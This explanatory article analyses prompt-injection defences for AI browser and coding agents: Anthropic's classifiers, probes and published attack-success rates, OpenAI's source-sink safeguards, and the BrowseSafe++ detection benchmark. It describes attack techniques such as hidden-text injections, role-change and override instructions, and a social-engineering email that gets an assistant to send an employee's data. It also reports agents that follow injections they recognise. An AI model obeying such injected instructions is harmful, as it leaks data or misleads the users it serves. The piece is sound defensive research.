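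Anthropic moved the extension from a research preview to a wider beta release in November 2025 and described its main defences. One is training, in which Claude reads simulated web pages with injections and receives a reward for recognising them and refusing to comply. Another is a set of classifiers that scan all untrusted content entering the model's input, looking for commands in hidden text, altered images and deceptive parts of a page's interface. When a classifier flags something, an intervention changes how Claude behaves. Anthropic didn't say whether the intervention was a warning like the one in its coding agent.

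### The test of November 2025

Anthropic tested four models against an automated attacker that tried and combined techniques known to work. The attacker had 100 attempts in each web environment. The table gives the share of injections that succeeded, out of those the model came across.

| Model | Model alone | With old safeguards | With new safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4 | 13.8% | 10.7% | 2.0% |
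| Sonnet 4.5 | 13.8% | 10.8% | 1.9% |
| Haiku 4.5 | 12.0% | 11.1% | 2.4% |
| Opus 4.5 | 8.0% | 7.6% | 1.4% |

The old safeguards made little difference. For Opus 4.5, the difference between 8.0% and 7.6% could easily be due to chance, since each figure comes from only 2,200 to 3,200 attempts, probably in a few dozen environments. The new safeguards prevented 80% to 86% of the attacks that worked on the model without safeguards.

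Each row compares one model with itself, so it separates the effect of the safeguards from the effect of training. It doesn't separate the classifiers from the intervention, because Anthropic improved both. If the same attacks occur in each condition, then

success with safeguards = success without them × (1 − *d* × *r*),

where *d* is the share of otherwise successful attacks that the classifiers flag and *r* is the share of those that the intervention stops. For Opus 4.5 with the new safeguards, *d* × *r* is 0.825. The classifiers could have flagged 82.5% of these attacks with an intervention that always worked, or 95% with one that worked 87% of the time. With the old safeguards the product was only 0.05. That could mean poor classifiers, or good ones whose flags had little effect on the model.

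The test also measured only attacks. A classifier that flagged every page might have produced the same low rates and made the extension useless.

### Attempts and scenarios in the system cards

Anthropic publishes a system card, a long report on tests and safeguards, with each major model. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, gives both the share of browser attack attempts that succeed, as in November, and the share of scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeds. The second rate is usually higher and rises as the attacker gets more attempts. The later cards also give both rates.

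The table shows the results for each newly released model. "Thinking" means that the model reasons in writing before it acts.

| Date and model | Test | Successful attempts, without and with safeguards | Scenarios with a success, without and with safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025, Opus 4.5 | 100 attempts per environment | 8.0% → 1.4% | not given |
| February 2026, Opus 4.6 without extended thinking | 389 scenarios, 10 attempts each | 0.49% → 0.08% | 2.8% → 0.8% |
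| May 2026, Opus 4.8 with thinking | 129 scenarios, 10 attempts each | 31.5% → 0.5% | 62.8% → 3.9% |
| July 2026, Opus 5 with thinking | 129 scenarios, 10 attempts each | 3.7% → 0% | 8.5% → 0% |
| September 2026, Fable 5.1 with thinking | 110 scenarios, 10 attempts each | 2.6% → 0% | 9.1% → 0% |

These rows don't form a single trend, because the test changed. The February test was evidently easier than November's for the same model and safeguards. Without safeguards, 5.1% to 6.4% of attempts against Opus 4.5 succeeded in February, compared with 8.0% in November. With the safeguards that Anthropic had introduced in November, 0.21% of attempts succeeded in the February test, compared with 1.4% in the original one. February's higher figure of 16% to 19% without safeguards is the share of scenarios in which an attack succeeded, not the share of attempts.

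The jump in May has the opposite cause. Almost no attacks on Opus 4.8 succeeded in the old test, so Anthropic hired professional attackers to find new ones on more complex websites. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.8 shows that its predecessor, Opus 4.7, did even worse against the new attacks, and 40% of attempts succeeded.

The May and July rows are comparable because Anthropic repeated the result for Opus 4.8 in July alongside the new one for Opus 5. The fall from 31.5% to 3.7% therefore probably reflects a more resistant model. September's test had fewer scenarios, and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 gives Opus 5 a rate of 2.1% on it, so Fable 5.1's 2.6% is not an improvement on Opus 5's 3.7% in July.

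With no successes in 129 scenarios, the true success rate could still be as high as 2.3%, at 95% confidence. The attackers had developed these attacks against Opus 4.7, and the testers then applied them to later models, so the result is good evidence about attacks that carry over from an older model but weaker evidence about an attacker who practises on the current one. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* was premature in this respect. In September, one attack succeeded against another model, Fable 5, with all the safeguards running.

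The safeguards also protected some models far better than others. In May they lowered attack success from 31.5% to 0.5% for Opus 4.8, but only from 50.7% to 23.6% for the older Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic describes the detectors as probes, which read a model's activations, so their accuracy may vary from model to model. Sonnet 4.6 may also have been worse at responding when the detectors flagged text as an injection.

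### Checking what comes in and what goes out

The July and September tests used auto mode, which combines the probes with a second classifier that examines the agent's actions. In the coding agent, Anthropic built this classifier on Sonnet 4.6, and it checks each proposed action against a set of criteria in place of a human approver. In the browser, according to Anthropic's *Use Claude in Chrome safely*, a flagged action either doesn't run or waits for the user's approval.

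An attack has to get past both the probes and the action classifier. If each missed 10% of attacks and their errors were independent, only 1% would get through, but if they missed the same attacks, 10% would. Anthropic says that the layers fail independently because one acts on incoming data and the other on outgoing actions, but the card has no data on how often their errors coincide. An injection that gives a convincing reason for a harmful action might well get past both.

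The results for Opus 4.8 suggest that the action classifier had few attacks left to stop. In May, when the safeguards were apparently probes alone, attacks succeeded in 5 of the 129 scenarios with thinking and in none without it. In July, with auto mode, they succeeded in one scenario with thinking and one without. These differences are too small to show how much the classifier adds.

For coding agents, Anthropic gives separate results for the probes. The security firm Gray Swan trained an automated attacker on 40 scenarios using earlier Claude models, then gave it 200 attempts in each scenario against newer models.

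| Model, with thinking | Successful attempts, without probes | Successful attempts, with probes | Scenarios with a success, without probes | Scenarios with a success, with probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 56.9% | 12.8% | 38 of 40 | 36 of 40 |
| Opus 5 | 90.9% | 18.2% | 40 of 40 | 40 of 40 |
| Sonnet 5 | 19.5% | 15.8% | 36 of 40 | 35 of 40 |

For the first two models, the probes stopped about four fifths of the attempts that would otherwise have succeeded, but the attacker still succeeded at least once in nearly every scenario. Anthropic regards this as a stress test because a real attacker wouldn't usually know the exact scenario or be able to make 200 attempts unnoticed. That is reasonable, but the test would have been more demanding if the attacker had trained against the probes, which it apparently had not.

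Another safety measure made some browser attacks easier. Fable 5.1 has classifiers that block risky requests about cybersecurity and biology, which an older model then answers. In September's test without injection safeguards, an older model took over in 16% of attempts, and those attempts accounted for 21 of the 29 successful attacks. Opus 4.8 handled about 120 attempts, of which 20 (about 17%) succeeded. Fable 5.1 handled about 920, and fewer than 1% succeeded. The main weakness was clearly the replacement model, although the attempts that triggered a switch may not have been typical.

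### The missing false alarm rate

None of the four cards gives a false positive rate for injection scanning in its section on prompt injection. The closest figure is Anthropic's report in February that its updated safeguards raised 15 times fewer false alarms in production traffic than the previous ones. This could mean the rate fell from 15% to 1%, or from 1.5% to 0.1%. If errors are independent, an agent reading 50 harmless pages would have a 39% chance of at least one false alarm at a rate of 1%, and a 5% chance at 0.1%.

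The reduction seems to have weakened protection somewhat. For Opus 4.6, attacks succeeded in 3 of the 389 scenarios with the updated safeguards, compared with 1 under the previous ones. The number also rose by two for each of the other two models compared. These differences are small, and the trade would be sensible if the previous safeguards often interrupted ordinary browsing.

In May, Anthropic wrote that Opus 4.8 balanced robustness and false positives better than Opus 4.7, but it again gave no rate. Outsiders therefore can't assess the company's scanner by the measure Liu and others use, the true positive rate at a 1% false positive rate. They can't work out the true positive rate from the published attack rates either, because those reflect both the scanner and the model's own resistance.

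### OpenAI's objection to filtering inputs

OpenAI is more sceptical of scanning. In March 2026 it argued that a filter between an agent and the outside world doesn't usually catch fully developed attacks. In its experience, the most effective real attacks increasingly resemble social engineering, in which an attacker tricks a person into helping.

OpenAI gives the example of an email that outside researchers reported in 2025. It looks like a routine follow-up about a company restructuring, lists several ordinary tasks for the reader, and says that the assistant already has permission to send an employee's details to a compliance service. In testing, it worked 50% of the time when the user asked for thorough research on the day's emails. The wording of such an attack need not look strange, so recognising it would require knowing whether the restructuring was real and whether the company used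 that service. This is why OpenAI compares the problem to detecting a lie.

OpenAI gives no detection rates to support the word "usually", and Anthropic's results count against the broadest version of the claim. Professional attackers wrote the browser attacks in the May test, and the safeguards still reduced the attack success rate against Opus 4.8 from 31.5% to 0.5%. Anthropic's probes may have more context than the filters OpenAI has in mind, because they read the activations of a model that is already working on the user's task. But these attackers had not practised against the probes, and a detector can lower the attack success rate by flagging too much. The coding test, in which attacks succeeded in 36 of 40 scenarios despite the probes, fits OpenAI's view better.

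OpenAI's alternative is to limit what a successful attack can do. It borrows source–sink analysis from software security. A source is a way for an attacker to influence the system, such as a web page, and a sink is a capability that becomes dangerous in the wrong context, such as sending data to a third party. A human customer service agent faces a similar situation. Some customers will lie to get a refund, so the company's systems limit how much any one customer can receive.

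In ChatGPT, a mechanism called Safe Url checks whether the assistant is about to send information from the conversation to a third party. If so, it either shows the user the information and asks for confirmation, or blocks the transmission and tells the assistant to find another way. Safe Url has to recognise sensitive information and the places it could go, but it doesn't have to determine whether the email was honest. It can't prevent harm that involves no transmission.

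The companies disagree less than this contrast suggests. Both train their models to resist injected instructions, and OpenAI says this training defeats most of the attacks it sees. Both also check actions before they take effect and ask the user about some of them. OpenAI says a defence can't rely only on filtering inputs, and Anthropic's doesn't. Their disagreement is about how much a scanner adds.

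Neither company considers the problem solved. OpenAI acknowledged in December 2025 that it might never be solved, according to The Decoder. Anthropic tells users that its configuration with Opus 4.8 reduces attack success to less than 0.08% in internal tests. It still strongly advises them not to use the extension to manage financial accounts, legal documents or medical information, and recommends starting with trusted sites and avoiding pages with content from unknown users.

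### A benchmark from pages that an agent read

*BrowseSafe++*, by researchers at the AI search company Perplexity and Purdue University, provides public evidence on several of these questions. Its benchmark contains 38,675 pairs of web pages that are identical except that one page in each pair contains an injection. Most of the injections come from pages that a deployed browser agent read between September 2025 and September 2026. The researchers kept the injections unchanged and rewrote the rest of each page to protect privacy.

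The page collection gives a rare look at a scanner in use. The agent's own detector, a language model, had flagged about 603,000 pages, and the researchers added others that matched 25 text patterns. Three models then classified each page twice, and the researchers kept pages classified as containing an injection at least four times out of six. Only 58,036 pages passed, so at most about one in ten of the detector's flags were correct by that standard.

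The same process probably makes injections in the benchmark easier to detect than those on the web. It left out any injection that both the detector and the text patterns missed, then removed any that most of the voting models failed to recognise.

The researchers tested language models with one fixed detection prompt. They also trained a small detector, BrowseSafe-Guard, with 0.8 billion parameters. The table gives F1 and FPR for three versions of each page. The accessibility tree is a structured outline of the kind browsers provide for screen readers.

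| Detector | HTML: F1 | HTML: FPR | Markdown: F1 | Markdown: FPR | Tree: F1 | Tree: FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseSafe-Guard | 0.983 | 1.4% | 0.933 | 7.4% | 0.930 | 5.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.916 | 14.3% | 0.913 | 15.1% | 0.916 | 13.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.889 | 22.7% | 0.901 | 19.2% | 0.907 | 17.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.893 | 21.0% | 0.890 | 21.2% | 0.897 | 19.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.882 | 25.3% | 0.895 | 21.0% | 0.874 | 27.6% |
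| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.865 | 4.0% | 0.849 | 3.8% | 0.844 | 4.8% |

Half of the test pages contain an injection, so F1 favours detectors that flag pages readily. The published accuracy on HTML implies that GPT-6 Astra caught about 97% of attacks and Opus 5.5 about 80%. GPT-6 Astra has the higher F1, but it would raise more than three times as many false alarms as Opus 5.5. False alarms would matter more on the web than in this test, because nearly all web pages are harmless.

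A different prompt might change these rates considerably. The researchers apparently used Sonnet 5 to confirm that the clean pages were harmless, yet the same model flagged more than a fifth of them when given the detection prompt.

BrowseSafe-Guard learned from the pairs. In addition to the usual cross-entropy loss for each page, its training includes the term

ln(1 + exp(*m* − *f*(attacked page) + *f*(clean page))),

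where *f* is the detector's score before conversion to a probability and *m* is the gap that the developers want between the two pages. Suppose *m* is 1. If the attacked page scores 2 and its clean copy 1.5, the term is 0.97. If they score 4 and 1, it falls to 0.13. The topic and layout are the same on both pages, so they can't help the detector widen the gap. Kale and Vishwanath's clean twins served a similar purpose for probes.

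The small detector costs about 18 cents per 1,000 pages, compared with roughly $19 to $181 for the leading models. But it trained on 29,500 pairs from the same collection as the test, while the other models received only a prompt, so its lead may shrink on other websites.

### When the detector and the agent see different pages

A browser agent may read a page's source code (HTML), a simplified text version (Markdown) or a screenshot, and its detector may read a different one. *BrowseSafe++* shows that the version matters even when all three contain the complete injection. GPT-5.5 did better than Gemini 3.1 Pro on HTML but worse on Markdown and screenshots, so a company that chose a detector by its HTML score could choose the wrong one for an agent that reads Markdown.

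The effect also depends on the attack. On Markdown, TPR fell by 14 to 16 points for attacks that assign the model a new role, offer it a tool or try to override its preferences, but by only 4 points for attacks that openly tell it to disregard earlier instructions.

Of the attacks that the open model GPT-OSS 20B caught, 18% triggered a flag in only one of the three text versions. Counting a flag in any version as a detection raised its TPR from 73.7% in the best single version to 87.7%, but this rule also combines the false alarms from all three. GPT-OSS wrongly flagged 35% of clean pages in the accessibility tree alone, so its combined FPR must be at least that high.

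Some models detect injections less accurately in screenshots than in text. GPT-5.4 nano's F1 fell from 0.784 on its best text version to 0.375 on screenshots, and Claude Haiku 4.5's fell from 0.739 to 0.648. A version of BrowseSafe-Guard trained on screenshots scored 0.933, with a false positive rate of 6.1%.

These results probably understate the problem because the researchers kept only injections that appeared in all four versions. If an injection didn't, they moved it, and they dropped the pair after three failed attempts. On the real web, the HTML may contain white text on a white background that doesn't show in a screenshot, and a screenshot may show words in a picture that are missing from the text. A detector that reads only one version can miss an injection if the agent reads another. It is safer to scan exactly what enters the agent's input, as Anthropic says it does.

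### Models that recognise an injection and follow it

A model can flag an injection when asked to look for one, yet follow the same injection while doing a task. *BrowseSafe++* tested fifteen models on each attacked page twice, once asking whether the page contained an injection and once assigning an ordinary task. In 74% of the cases in which a model followed an injection, it also flagged that injection in the other test. Sonnet 5 both flagged and followed the injection on 19.7% of pages, compared with 2.0% for GPT-5.5.

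The 74% result shows that models often obey attacks for reasons other than failing to recognise them, although part of that figure is unsurprising because most of these models flag nearly every attack when asked. A separate detector can help because it checks for attacks explicitly, provided that its answer reaches the agent and changes what the agent does.

The figure for Sonnet 5 may include partial compliance, because another model judged whether each response had followed the injection. A second experiment used a stricter test, counting an injection as successful only if the attacker achieved a specific goal. The original injections then succeeded against Sonnet 5 on 2.1% of tasks. An automated attacker next revised each failed injection, making up to 64 attempts per task.

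| Agent | Original injections | Revised injections | Revised, goal is a changed answer | Revised, goal is an action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 5 | 2.1% | 30.7% | 40.6% | 7.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.5% | 65.2% | 81.4% | 28.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.9% | 92.9% | 96.9% | 83.5% |

In Anthropic's September test, also without injection safeguards, attacks succeeded against Sonnet 5 in 2 of 110 scenarios (1.8%). The tests differ in their websites, goals and number of attempts, but the gap between 1.8% and 30.7% suggests how much an attacker may gain by adapting to the model.

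The last two columns show that it was much easier to change what Sonnet 5 or GPT-5.5 told the user than to make it do something. If the party organiser asks her browser agent to compare caterers, and one site contains a request to be listed first, the agent can obey without sending, buying or deleting anything. An action classifier would have nothing suspicious to block, so her protection would depend on the model's training and the scan of the page.
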